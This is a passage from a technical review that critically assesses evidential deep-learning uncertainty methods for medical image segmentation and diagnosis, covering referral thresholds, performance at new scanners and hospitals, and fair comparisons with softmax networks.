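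The average is highest for the correct outline and barely differs between the missed lesion and a healthy scan. Averaging only the 300 most uncertain voxels gives 0.5 for A, 0.8 for B and 0.02 for C, which is the right order. But a few noisy voxels at the edge of the image could also produce a high score. If the network labels the whole lesion as background with low uncertainty, no summary of the uncertainty map will reveal it.

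Tan and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. They compared each slice's average uncertainty with its Dice score. If uncertainty is a good warning of poor segmentation, the rank correlation between the two should be strongly negative. For the prostate, it was −0.42 for the evidential u, −0.44 for softmax entropy, −0.53 for dropout and −0.62 for the ensemble, so the evidential network was the worst at ranking slices even though it was the best at locating wrong pixels. For the heart, all four correlations were between −0.72 and −0.80. One likely reason is that a larger organ has a longer boundary, which raises the average uncertainty, but usually also has a higher Dice score.

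DEviS also averages uncertainty, and it adds a rule for choosing the threshold. For each validation image, it converts the average uncertainty ū into a confidence, exp(−ū), and calculates the gap between this confidence and the accuracy. The threshold is the ū of the image with the largest gap, so a single confident failure can determine how many scans the software rejects. Suppose three validation images have average uncertainties of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30 and accuracies of 0.94, 0.92 and 0.90. The third has the largest gap, so the threshold is 0.30. If the accuracy of the first image were 0.60, that image would have the largest gap, and the threshold would drop to 0.05. All three images would then count as unreliable.

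Zou and colleagues also describe ū as the average uncertainty "corresponding to the ground truth". If this means the average inside the expert's outline, a clinic could not calculate it for a new scan, because the scan would have no such outline.

A volume range may be more useful to a doctor than an average. In *Segmenting with Confidence*, Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues calculate one for meningiomas, the most common primary brain tumours. They train five evidential networks and, for each voxel, draw many tumour probabilities from the networks' distributions. Voxels above 0.5 at the low end of the 95% range make up the smallest plausible tumour, and those above 0.5 at the high end make up the largest. If the range is 3.0 to 4.2 cubic centimetres, a later measurement of 4.0 is weak evidence of growth. In Scan B the method would report a range from 0 to about 0.3 cubic centimetres, so the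 missed lesion would still show up in the upper end of the range.

On 68 scans from 43 patients, the 95% ranges from five evidential networks contained the true volume 93% of the time when the networks had mixed designs and 87% when they shared one design. Ranges from dropout contained it only 66% to 72% of the time. However, wider ranges contain the truth more often, and the comparison does not list the average width for each method. Guennoun and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five ordinary networks but report only its Dice score, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over dropout comes from the evidential outputs and how much from using five networks.

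### Expert disagreement and a network's ignorance

Experts often draw the edge of a tumour differently, because the tumour blends into the surrounding tissue or touches a vessel that looks the same on the scan. This uncertainty is aleatoric, whereas uncertainty about a kind of tumour that was absent from the network's training data is epistemic. A doctor might accept the network's outline where the edge is ambiguous, but would want to redraw it for a kind of tumour that the network wasn't trained on.

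In principle, an evidential network can distinguish a disputed edge from an unfamiliar tumour by giving the edge plenty of evenly split evidence and the tumour very little. The usual training loss does not do this. Suppose that voxels that look alike are labelled "tumour" in half of the training scans and "background" in the other half. In each scan, the KL penalty reduces the evidence for the class that contradicts the label, so evidence for both classes shrinks. With squared error and the penalty weight of 0.2 that Tan and colleagues chose, the average loss is lowest near α = (1.75, 1.75), where u is about 0.57, however many scans there are. For a voxel with consistent labels, u falls towards zero. On familiar scans, then, u is high mainly where labels conflict, although many researchers treat it as a measure of missing knowledge.

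The published maps fit this explanation. Zou and colleagues found high uncertainty along the edge of the liver. Guennoun and colleagues separated the average variance within each network from the disagreement between networks, and in difficult cases both were high along the tumour's border. Tan and colleagues compared u with separate formulas for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and all three correlated with errors about equally well (0.48 to 0.51 for the prostate and 0.51 to 0.54 for the heart). *Principle-Guided Supervision for Interpretable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) notes that entropy, variance and evidential scores do not explicitly separate the sources of uncertainty.

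In another experiment, Tan and colleagues trained on a few labelled slices, added labels for the most uncertain of the remaining slices, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Choosing slices by evidential uncertainty did not speed up learning compared with choosing them at random, though it should have if u measured what the network had yet to learn. The final Dice scores were 0.81 for the prostate and 0.94 for the heart, compared with 0.80 and 0.93 for random choice.

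None of these studies compared the uncertainty map with outlines by several experts, which would be the direct test. Guennoun and colleagues came closest by asking a neuroradiologist to rate how difficult each tumour was to outline. The volume ranges tended to be wider for difficult tumours, but the difference was not statistically significant, probably because there were few very difficult cases. They write that validating the uncertainty will require several experts to outline the same scans.

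### Another dataset, scanner or hospital

The table sorts the studies by how far their test scans differed from the training scans, and lists what each study scored.

| Study | Familiar scans | Added noise, blur or masking | Real change in the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Dice and uncertainty | Dice and uncertainty | none |
| Zou and colleagues (DEviS) | Dice and uncertainty | Dice and uncertainty | poor-quality photographs; another hospital with a different disease |
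| Huang and colleagues (MMEF) | Dice and uncertainty | none | none |
| Tan and colleagues | Dice and uncertainty | none | none |
| Guennoun and colleagues | Dice and uncertainty | four scans, judged by eye | another hospital, Dice only |

Two of the five studies test only on scans similar to their training data, and one goes no further than synthetically damaged scans. The BraTS collections include scans from various scanners and protocols, but researchers usually divide them at random, so a network has probably trained on scans from every hospital in its test set. To test on a new hospital, researchers would have to leave one out of training.

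Zou and colleagues tested their filter on two real changes in the images. In the first, they trained DEviS on 300 sharp photographs of the retina, then tested it on 159 good photographs and 141 poor ones with bad lighting, blur or low contrast. The filter rejected only 6 of the good photographs (4%) but kept 61 of the poor ones (43%). Because the faults were real, this is a better test than artificial noise, but all the photographs came from the same collection.

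For the other test, they trained on retinal scans of 25 patients from Johns Hopkins and tested on 5 more from Johns Hopkins and 10 from Duke University. The uncertainty differed clearly between the two test groups. But the Duke patients had diabetic macular oedema, a swelling of the retina, while the Johns Hopkins scans showed no disease. The filter may have responded to the swelling, the scanner or both, and with 15 test patients the result is preliminary. The difference between hospitals also does not show that the uncertainty was higher where the outlines were wrong.

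Guennoun and colleagues had the best data for such a test, with expert outlines for 353 meningioma patients from Duke and networks trained at the University of California San Francisco. The networks' outlines had a median Dice score of 0.92 on the Duke scans, compared with 0.95 on the San Francisco scans. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that an evidential network can outline tumours accurately at a new hospital. For the Duke patients, however, Guennoun and colleagues report only the accuracy of the outlines, not how often the volume ranges contained the true volume.

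## Diagnosis with referral of uncertain images

A diagnostic network assigns one class to a whole image, such as "glaucoma" for a photograph of the retina. An evidential version also outputs one uncertainty mass u for the image. A clinic can compare u with a threshold, which developers usually set using validation images held back from training. If u is above the threshold, a doctor reads the image; otherwise, the software reports the diagnosis automatically. *Vision transformer-based uncertainty quantification for triaging skin lesions* proposes this procedure for deciding which skin lesions need a biopsy.

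### A retinal system with nine conditions

*Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes UIOS, an evidential network for retinal photographs. It recognises normal retinas and eight conditions: tigroid fundus (a striped appearance of the retina), pathological myopia, glaucoma, retinal vein occlusion, retinal detachment, age-related macular degeneration, diabetic retinopathy and central serous chorioretinopathy. The images came from five eye clinics with different cameras. Wang and colleagues randomly split 10,034 of them into 6,016 for training, 2,008 for validation and 2,010 for testing.

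The uncertainty threshold was chosen using the network's predictions on the validation images. Each possible threshold has a true positive rate, the share of wrong predictions with uncertainty above it, and a false positive rate, the share of correct predictions with uncertainty above it. The chosen threshold, 0.1158, had the highest value of 2 × true positive rate − false positive rate. With nine classes, the uncertainty is u = 9/S, where S is the total evidence plus nine, so an image needs at least 69 units of evidence to be reported automatically.

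This rule allows more or fewer extra referrals per error caught, depending on how many errors the network makes. If the network misclassified 60 of the 2,008 validation images, catching one more error would justify referring up to 65 more correctly classified images. The rule does not limit how many images a doctor has to read, and it does not account for images from elsewhere.

Some ambiguous images pass, as with any threshold on u alone. If the network assigned 45 units of evidence to glaucoma and 45 to retinal vein occlusion, u would be 0.09 and the software would automatically report one of the two diseases, even though its predicted probability would be 0.46.

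Wang and colleagues tested UIOS on three sets of images showing conditions it was trained to recognize. The first, internal set resembles the training images. The second has 435 images from a public collection of the Joint Shantou International Eye Center, where several of the researchers work, so it is a fairly mild test of how UIOS performs at a new hospital. The third has 3,716 images with early or ambiguous signs of disease. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive diagnoses that are correct, averaged over the nine conditions. The softmax network has the same ResNet-50 design with an ordinary output layer.

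| Test images | Number | F1, softmax | F1, UIOS | F1, UIOS after referral | Referred | Correct among the referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | 2,010 | 92.20 | 97.29 | 99.55 | 196 (9.75%) | 162 |
| Another source | 435 | 80.69 | 87.19 | 97.01 | 101 (23.22%) | 67 |
| Early or ambiguous signs | 3,716 | 64.74 | 77.15 | 91.91 | 1,767 (47.55%) | 1,118 |

Referral raised F1 on all three sets, but the number of images for doctors to read grew quickly. On the hardest set, doctors would have to read about 1,770 of the 3,716 images, 1,118 of which the network had already classified correctly. On the internal set, the network had correctly classified 162 of the 196 referred images, so about five of every six referrals were unnecessary.

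The automatic reports were also less reliable on the hardest set, even though the share of images referred was five times as high. If F1 is taken as a rough stand-in for accuracy, about 8 of the 1,814 automatic reports on the internal set were wrong (about 0.5%), compared with about 160 of 1,949 on the hardest set (about 8%). Macular degeneration was the worst case, with an F1 of 76.63 after referral.

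### The extra loss term

UIOS is trained with the cross-entropy loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, plus a KL penalty on evidence for wrong classes. In the preprint by Wang and colleagues, this loss alone gave lower F1 scores than the softmax network on most test sets. They fixed this by adding the term −ln(b_k / τ), where b_k is the belief mass of the true class and τ is a temperature that rises from 0.01 to 1 during training.

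In the printed formula, the temperature τ has no effect on what the network learns, because dividing by it inside the logarithm only adds a constant to the loss. The rest of the term rewards evidence for the true class. With nine classes, it falls from 0.22 at 36 units of evidence to 0.10 at 90, so it keeps pushing evidence upwards on training images. This may help separate typical images from unfamiliar ones, but it also means that much of the improvement over softmax comes from the extra term and not just the evidential output. Repeated training runs with matched random seeds would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

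### Why F1 after referral is flattering

The abstract of the UIOS study compares UIOS's F1 after its uncertain images were referred with the softmax network's F1 on all images. On the hardest set, for example, UIOS scored 91.91% on 1,949 images and the softmax network scored 64.74% on 3,716. Without referral, the difference between the two networks was 12 percentage points instead of 27.

Any warning that is better than chance will raise accuracy on the remaining images, and referring more images usually raises it further. Suppose a network classifies 100 images and gets 20 wrong. Warning A refers 10 images, 8 of them errors, which leaves 12 errors in 90 images and an accuracy of 87%. Warning B refers 50 images, 16 of them errors, which leaves 4 errors in 50 images and an accuracy of 92%. B's accuracy is higher, but about two thirds of its referrals are unnecessary, compared with a fifth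 of A's. A fair comparison would have both warnings refer the same number of images or use the whole risk-coverage curve.

Wang and colleagues also compared UIOS with softmax entropy, Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble and test-time augmentation, which averages predictions over altered copies of an image. UIOS had the highest F1 after referral, though its lead over the ensemble on the internal set was not statistically significant. Because each method had its own threshold, the methods could refer different shares of images, so a higher F1 could reflect more referrals as well as better ones. The ensemble was also weaker than a standard one, because its members were snapshots from a single training run instead of separately trained networks.

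### Untrained diseases and wrong images

Referral is also meant to catch images that the network cannot classify correctly. Wang and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.1158 and tested this with diseases absent from training, unusable photographs, and images that do not show the retina in the usual way. The last group included optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section, and OCT angiography, which shows its blood vessels.

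| Test images | Number | Flagged | Given an automatic diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained diseases, same clinics | 1,380 | 86.67% | 184 |
| Untrained diseases, public collection | 502 | 82.27% | 89 |
| Unusable retinal photographs | 1,066 | 89.40% | 113 |
| OCT scans | 6,396 | 99.81% | 12 |
| OCT angiography | 304 | 99.01% | 3 |
| Everyday photographs | 17,125 | 96.18% | 654 |

An ordinary softmax network without a threshold would have diagnosed all of these images, so flagging more than 80% of the untrained diseases is an improvement. But 184 patients in the first group would have been diagnosed with a disease they do not have or told their retina was normal. The evidential network flagged a smaller share of the everyday photographs than of the OCT scans, although the photographs look least like a retina, so low evidence does not depend only on how strange an image looks to a person.

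UIOS flagged the largest share of images on most of these sets, but softmax entropy flagged slightly more on the public collection's images of diseases absent from training, and the ensemble flagged slightly more on OCT angiography.

*Few-shot out-of-distribution detection for automated screening in retinal OCT images* (Araújo, Aresta and colleagues, 2023) reports a much weaker result for an evidential network. The study trained networks to recognise a normal retina and three forms of macular degeneration in OCT scans from two manufacturers' devices. The diseases left out of training were diabetic macular oedema, retinal vein occlusion and the inherited Stargardt disease. These are hard to tell from the trained classes because oedema and vein occlusion cause fluid in the retina, as "wet" macular degeneration does, and Stargardt disease resembles late "dry" macular degeneration. An easier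 test used ordinary retinal photographs instead of OCT scans. The table shows the AUROC for separating unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

| Method and score | Untrained diseases | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential, u | 0.647 | 0.644 |
| Evidential, entropy | 0.657 | 0.793 |
| Softmax, entropy | 0.706 | 0.614 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, best score | 0.715 | 0.891 |
| Ensemble of 20, best score | 0.717 | 0.991 |
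| Evidential, feature distance | 0.817 | 0.996 |
| Softmax, feature distance | 0.851 | 0.994 |

The uncertainty mass was among the weakest scores on both tests. Cosine distance, which is based on the angle between an image's features and the average features of each class, worked far better, even with the same evidential network. The features therefore contained information about unfamiliar images that was missing from the evidence. This fits the earlier road-scene studies, in which measures of feature density could detect unknown objects.

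The studies differ partly because UIOS had an easier task. On its internal test, the threshold flagged 87% of images of diseases absent from training and left 90% of familiar images unflagged, an average of 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. If the 3,716 early and ambiguous images replace the familiar ones, the average drops to 0.70, because the threshold leaves only 52% of them unflagged. Clinics see both typical and early cases, so a realistic figure is probably between the two.

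Araújo and colleagues also trained the softmax network with an extra "reject" class, using a few examples of the diseases left out of its original training. With four scans per disease, the AUROC for these diseases rose to 0.935. It was only 0.671 on the retinal photographs, so the network had learned to recognise the added diseases rather than unfamiliar images in general.

### Reusing the method with other scanners

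Several members of the UIOS group applied the method to OCT scans. In *Enhancing Diagnostic Reliability of Foundation Model with Uncertainty Estimation in OCT Images*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2024) combined an evidential output with RETFound, a model pre-trained on a very large collection of retinal images. They froze RETFound's weights and trained only small additional layers. Their network recognises 11 conditions, and in *Enhancing AI reliability* (2024) they extended it to 16.

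They set a new threshold instead of reusing 0.1158, and they changed the rule for choosing it. They removed validation images one by one, starting with the most uncertain, and recalculated the accuracy and the share of diseased images among the rest. They stopped when either fell below its starting value. The resulting threshold depends on how many diseased images the validation set contains, so a screening programme with mostly healthy patients could get a different one.

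The internal test used 19,046 scans from two Topcon scanner models. Peng and colleagues then applied the same threshold to 7,416 scans from five public collections, recorded on several kinds of OCT scanner. This is the best test of an evidential referral threshold on unfamiliar devices among these studies, although the researchers included only scans with characteristic signs of the conditions the model was trained on.

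On the internal test, the uncertainty threshold referred 9.92% of scans, most of which the network had classified correctly (7.83% of all scans). On the external scans, the network classified 88.75% correctly, but the threshold referred 40.40% of all scans despite a correct diagnosis. Accuracy on the scans it did not refer was 92.73%. If the external figures all describe the same pooled scans, the threshold referred about 48% of them.

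The table compares these results with those of UIOS. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures. The UIOS values in those columns are approximate and again use F1 instead of accuracy.

| System and test images | Referred | Referred although correct | Errors among automatic reports | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIOS, internal | 10% | 8% | 0.5% | 81% |
| UIOS, another source | 23% | 15% | 3% | 77% |
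| UIOS, early or ambiguous signs | 48% | 30% | 8% | 80% |
| Peng and colleagues, internal | 10% | 8% | 1.4% | 63% |
| Peng and colleagues, other scanners | 48% | 40% | 7.3% | 66% |

In both systems, the threshold referred a fairly constant share of the errors. This is encouraging because uncertainty still rose on many of the images that the networks got wrong. But the networks made many more errors on the unfamiliar images, so more errors also went unreferred. Most of the additional referrals were images that the networks had read correctly, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the difference between scanners caused this.

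The change of scanner also affects the tests on untrained diseases. The OCT network flagged 84.72% of 6,656 scans of untrained diseases from the researchers' own clinic, and 89.55% of 497 such scans from elsewhere. It also flagged about half of the scans of *trained* diseases taken on other scanners, so some of the flags on the external scans of untrained diseases were probably caused by the scanner rather than the disease.

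Peng and colleagues made a fairer comparison of referral than the UIOS study did. They plotted accuracy against the share of scans kept, and the area under this curve was 97.03% for their network and 89.23% for UIOS retrained on OCT scans. Without referral, RETFound had almost the same accuracy as their network on the external scans (88.08%), but Peng and colleagues did not give it an uncertainty score such as entropy. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of a better underlying model more clearly than the benefit of evidential training.

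Referral also relies on the doctor being right more often than the network. Peng and colleagues asked a junior ophthalmologist and a retinal specialist to diagnose 1,000 scans. The network had an F1 of 95.17%, the junior doctor 61.93%, and the specialist either 76.72% or 71.72% (the study reports both). The doctors saw only one cross-section per patient and would probably do better in a clinic, where they look at a whole stack. The network's uncertainty was higher on scans that it misread but was unrelated to whether the two doctors disagreed. The referred scans would therefore not necessarily be the ones that doctors find difficult.

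### Pooled datasets are not new hospitals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Ordinal Deep Learning for cross-Dataset Diabetic Retinopathy Grading*, El Bellaj, Benradi and colleagues (2026) trained an evidential network to grade the severity of diabetic retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4. They pooled images from three public collections, APTOS, Messidor-2 and part of EyePACS, and divided the pool into training, validation and test images. Despite the "cross-dataset" in its title, the study therefore did not test the network on images from a new source.

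The network uses the order of the grades by splitting grading into four yes-or-no questions (whether the grade is above 0, 1, 2 and 3) instead of collecting evidence for five separate classes. Each question has its own evidence for "yes" and "no", and the probability of "yes" is (e_yes + 1) / (e_yes + e_no + 2). The probability of each grade is the difference between neighbouring "yes" probabilities. If these are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.05, the grade probabilities are 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. The formula allows a later "yes" probability to be higher than an earlier one, which would make a grade's probability negative. Unlike the original evidential loss, this one also penalises evidence for the correct answer.

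The network's accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 82.6% for an ordinary network that answers the same four questions. Its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large grading mistakes more than small ones, was 0.940, compared with 0.918. El Bellaj and colleagues report that misclassified images tended to have higher uncertainty, but give no AUROC, threshold or referral curve. They suggest automatically reporting images with low uncertainty, but do not measure how many errors that would let through. All three collections contributed training images, so the results do not show how well the network would perform on images from a fourth.

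Sheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ORDER-DR*, used a better study design for a non-evidential retinopathy network. They chose the network and its decision thresholds using only validation images from APTOS, then tested both on 1,744 images from Messidor-2. They describe "threshold shift" on external data as an obstacle to using such networks in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* cites an earlier finding that image classifiers lose substantial accuracy when moved from APTOS to IDRiD, another retinal collection.

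*A Reliable and Interpretable Framework of Multi-view Learning for Liver Fibrosis Staging* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used MRI scans of 342 patients from two scanners. Evidential networks produced an opinion for each of nine overlapping crops of the liver and one larger view, and Dempster's rule combined the ten opinions. For detecting cirrhosis, the calibration error was 0.154, compared with 0.256 for softmax and 0.183 for dropout, and accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 77.1% for both. The study split the patients into four groups and tested on each in turn, so, like the pooled retinopathy test, it did not hold out a scanner or hospital.

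Combining the views could also make a referral threshold useless, because it double counts evidence from overlapping crops of one scan, as an occupancy map can with repeated sensor readings. If each of the ten views assigns 0.5 to cirrhosis and 0.5 to "unknown", the combined unknown mass is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and the software would report cirrhosis with near certainty.

### Fixed thresholds with other uncertainty methods

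With other uncertainty methods, a threshold set on one dataset can also flag a larger share of images in another. *Enhancing a deep learning model for pulmonary nodule malignancy risk estimation* examined a network that estimates whether a lung nodule on a CT scan is cancer. A threshold set to flag the most uncertain 10% of nodules in a Danish lung cancer screening trial flagged 27% in a set of scans from clinical practice. A stricter threshold flagged 5% in the trial and 15% in the clinical scans.

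The network's AUROC for cancer was 0.62 on the nodules flagged as uncertain and 0.90 on the rest. Removing the flagged nodules raised the AUROC only from 0.88 to 0.90, and the improvement was not statistically significant. The clinic would have reviewed nearly three times the planned share of nodules for this small gain.

A clinic could avoid the extra workload by referring a fixed share of images instead of using a fixed threshold, but this can leave cases of retinopathy that need referral among the accepted images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, a network that measures distance from the training data referred 73 of 366 APTOS images to a doctor, and the other 293 contained no missed cases of such retinopathy. When the same network referred about 20% of images from DDR, another retinal collection, 519 such cases remained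 among the accepted images. A network adapted to DDR left only 72 at the same referral rate. The study attributes the failure to a weak ranking of cases by uncertainty, which changing the threshold could not fix.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found the same pattern in a more general test of networks that can decline to answer. As the test data moved further from the training data, accuracy on the accepted images fell further below what a perfect ranking would have achieved. The tests included cancer-detection tissue images from a different hospital system. If the ranking is poor, sending more images to a doctor adds little safety.

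High referral rates can also make automation pointless. In *TAM-Chain* (2026), a system for diagnosing thyroid cell samples referred 66.84% of 1,015 external images to a pathologist and still had a false negative rate of 3.83%. *SpatialUQ* (2026) describes chest X-ray networks with a threshold meant to keep sensitivity at 95% or more. Two networks met this target, with false negative rates of about 1%, by referring 96% and 98% of the images. With a third network, referring the most uncertain 9.2% of 25,596 images caught only 20% of the failures, and 45.5% of those referrals were unnecessary.

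### What happens to a threshold when images change

A change of camera can lower the evidence for every image, including images the network classifies correctly. Suppose UIOS assigns 100 units of evidence for "normal" to a photograph of a healthy retina, which gives a u of 0.083. If a different camera halves the evidence, u rises to 0.153 and the software refers the photograph, although the diagnosis is the same. Such referrals raise the referral rate without benefiting patients.

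The network can also assign high evidence to a wrong diagnosis. If it produces 100 units of evidence for "normal" on an image of early glaucoma, the software reports a healthy retina at any uncertainty threshold above 0.083. No doctor sees the image, and the miss rate rises.

Both effects occurred in the tests of UIOS and the OCT network, where the referral rate and the error rate among automatic reports each rose about fivefold or more. Lowering the threshold would reduce the errors but raise the referral rate further. A threshold chosen at the first hospital cannot guarantee either rate at the second.

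The obvious remedy is to choose the threshold again with labelled images from the new site. *TRUST* (2026) did this for a network that dismisses mammograms with a low risk of cancer. It trained the network on the RSNA collection and applied it to another collection, NLBS, without changing the weights. It used 20% of the NLBS cases to choose thresholds that would dismiss as many cases as possible while keeping a set share of the cancers for review, and tested on the other 80%.

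| Target share of cancers kept for review | Dismissed, ordinary cross-entropy network | Dismissed, TRUST |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.55% | 19.87% |
| 98% | target not reached | 12.95% |

The new thresholds kept the miss rate within the target at the new site, but radiologists would still have to read at least 80% of the cases. The two networks separated cancers from healthy cases almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.721 and 0.718, so most of the difference between them came from how they ranked the easiest cases.

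Choosing a threshold locally also takes a lot of labelled data, especially for rare diseases. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of automatic reports are wrong, a hospital would have to check about 300 of them without finding an error. To show that the software misses fewer than 5% of cancers, it would need about 60 cancers with none missed. If five in every 1,000 screened women have cancer, the hospital would need about 12,000 mammograms to find that many. It might have to start again if it gets a new scanner.

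## Controlled comparisons with ordinary classifiers in medical imaging

The referral studies rarely show how much evidential training contributed. UIOS, the retinal system, had an extra loss term and its own threshold. Peng and colleagues gave the ordinary version of their network no uncertainty score. To isolate the contribution, researchers have to train an ordinary and an evidential classifier that differ only in the output and the loss, and then treat both the same way.

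### What makes a comparison fair

The evidential and ordinary classifiers need the same backbone, the part of a network that turns an image into features, because a larger or better pre-trained backbone can improve accuracy and calibration whatever the loss. Each classifier also needs several training runs, because the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training images, can change the result by more than the choice of method does. If both methods use the same seeds, researchers can compare them seed by seed.

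A fair comparison also requires the same post-hoc calibration for both networks. Temperature scaling corrects a network that is overconfident or underconfident by a similar amount everywhere. Suppose network A overstates its accuracy by 10 percentage points on all images, while network B overstates it by 6 points on some images and understates it by 6 on others. B has the lower ECE, but temperature scaling may nearly eliminate A's error while barely changing B's. Comparing only the raw figures would credit B's training loss with an advantage that disappears after fitting a single temperature.

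A fair study also scores the detection of errors and the detection of unfamiliar images separately.

### Ultrasound images from several organs

Song and colleagues designed their ultrasound study around these requirements. They started with an evidential network that has an attention module, four specialised branches with a router to choose among them, and a gate controlled partly by uncertainty. They compared it with simpler designs on the same small backbone. The simplest replaces all these additions with one ordinary block but has nearly as many parameters (2.41 million against 2.44 million). The cleanest comparison in the study is between two versions of this simplest design, one trained with cross-entropy and the other with an evidential loss.

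Song and colleagues used two image collections, each with ten classes. The smaller has 4,403 images of the breast, kidney, pelvis, ovary and thyroid, and the larger has 16,520 images of the breast, kidney and liver. They used 65% of each collection for training, 10% for deciding when to stop training, 5% for fitting a temperature and 20% for testing. They trained every network with the same ten seeds and report averages.

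| Collection | Network | Macro-F1 | ECE, raw | ECE, scaled | AURC | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Softmax, simple | 0.783 | 0.078 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.936 |
| Smaller | Evidential, simple | 0.778 | 0.057 | 0.044 | 0.088 | 0.961 |
| Smaller | Evidential, elaborate | 0.790 | 0.051 | 0.039 | 0.083 | 0.960 |
| Larger | Softmax, simple | 0.923 | 0.017 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.933 |
| Larger | Evidential, simple | 0.927 | 0.048 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.930 |
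| Larger | Evidential, elaborate | 0.912 | 0.057 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.920 |

On the smaller collection, the three evidential designs were better calibrated than the three softmax designs before temperature scaling, with an expected calibration error of 0.051 to 0.060 compared with 0.077 to 0.085. After scaling, which needed only 219 labelled images, the softmax designs were better calibrated, with an error of 0.025 to 0.031 compared with 0.039 to 0.044. On the larger collection, the evidential designs had no advantage even before scaling.

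Softmax was also better at ranking predictions by how likely they were to be wrong. On the smaller collection, its error rate averaged over all referral rates (AURC) was 5.1%, against 8.3% for the elaborate evidential network. Accuracy also affects AURC, but the F1 scores were almost the same, so most of the gap probably comes from the ranking.

The evidential networks were better at recognising unfamiliar images in one of two tests. When networks trained on the smaller collection had to separate its images from fetal scans, the elaborate evidential network scored 0.960 and simple softmax scored 0.936. The 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.004 to 0.043, so the gain is small but probably real. The simple evidential network scored 0.961, which suggests that the gain came from the loss rather than the extra components. When networks trained on the larger collection had to recognise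 lung scans, the gap disappeared.

Song and colleagues set their decision rules before examining the results for the larger collection. A simpler network would count as good enough if the interval for its F1 difference stayed above −0.01. Results varied too much between seeds for any simpler network to pass or clearly fail. They therefore recommend the simple softmax network with temperature scaling for familiar images, because of its calibrated loss and simpler design, but do not call it a safe replacement where unfamiliar images matter.

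### What the ultrasound scores leave out

As with the OOD scores, Song and colleagues ranked errors by the top softmax probability rather than u, including for the evidential networks. The evidential loss trains a different probability.

The difference is large in this study because of its KL penalty. As printed, the penalty applies to the evidence for all classes, including the true one, and its weight rises to 1. By Shen and colleagues' formula, the best strength for a clear, familiar image is then S = 10 + 1/1 = 11, which means one unit of evidence and a u of 0.91. If such a network gives the true class one unit of evidence and each of the other nine classes 0.02, its Dirichlet probability for the true class is 0.18, while softmax on the same logits gives 0.90.

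Using softmax to turn the networks' outputs into probabilities therefore probably improved their calibration. The heavy penalty may also have made easy and doubtful images harder to tell apart, and so harder to rank well. The ultrasound results may not apply to most evidential classifiers, which exempt the true class from the penalty.

The study tested uncertainty as a control signal inside the elaborate network, where an auxiliary evidential output and the router's own evidence help set the weight given to the specialised branches. Song and colleagues forced this weight to its minimum and then to its maximum in three trained networks, and the results barely changed. Macro-F1 was 0.786 at the minimum and 0.788 at the maximum, against 0.787 when the network set the weight normally. Predictions at the two extremes differed on only 1.0% of images.

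Song and colleagues tested only the elaborate evidential network on breast images from the other collection. It assigned just 0.48% of the 648 images to another organ, but it distinguished benign from malignant lesions with an accuracy of 0.595. The ECE was 0.183 with raw probabilities and 0.194 with the temperature fitted on the original collection, so that temperature made calibration slightly worse. They did not test a softmax network on these images, and one might have done as badly or worse.

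Both collections lack patient identifiers, so images of one patient may be in both the training and test sets. This would inflate every method's measured performance.

### Blood smears with blur, stain changes and noise

Hasan and colleagues also ran a comparison on microscope images of blood, using networks that sort the images into benign cells and three stages of a leukaemia. They trained on one public collection and tested on 3,242 images from another, both clean and under 12 corruption conditions: blur, changed brightness, changed stain colour and added noise, each at three severities.

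The study used one backbone, ResNet-18, with five seeds for each of four methods: softmax, Monte Carlo dropout with 20 passes, and evidential networks with and without the KL penalty. Every method received the same damaged images. Unlike the ultrasound study, this one tested u, using it as the evidential networks' score for detecting errors. The table averages over the three severities and leaves out the evidential network without the KL penalty.

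| Images | ECE, softmax | ECE, dropout | ECE, evidential | Error AUROC, softmax | Error AUROC, dropout | Error AUROC, evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.149 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.994 |
| Blur | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.157 | 0.986 | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| Brightness | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.136 | 0.945 | 0.931 | 0.936 |
| Stain | 0.255 | 0.210 | 0.129 | 0.724 | 0.770 | 0.766 |
| Noise | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.337 | 0.783 | 0.734 | 0.830 |

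The ranking of the methods changes with the type of image damage and with the measure. Softmax was best at detecting errors on clean, blurred and brightness-shifted images, dropout on stain changes, and the evidential network on noise. The scores on clean images are weak evidence because every method classified more than 99.8% of them correctly and made only about three to five mistakes.

The evidential network's lower ECE on noisy images may only reflect moderate confidence on all images. On clean images it was right 99.9% of the time with an ECE of 0.149, so its average confidence must have been about 0.85. On noisy images it was right 51% of the time with an ECE of 0.337. If it was overconfident throughout, which is likely at that accuracy, its average confidence was again about 0.85. By the same arithmetic, the softmax network's confidence fell from nearly 1 to about 0.93, while its accuracy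 fell to 43%. Neither network lowered its confidence nearly enough. One possible reason, according to Tang and colleagues, is that variations in how a medical image was taken strongly activate a network's filters, producing large features and therefore high evidence.

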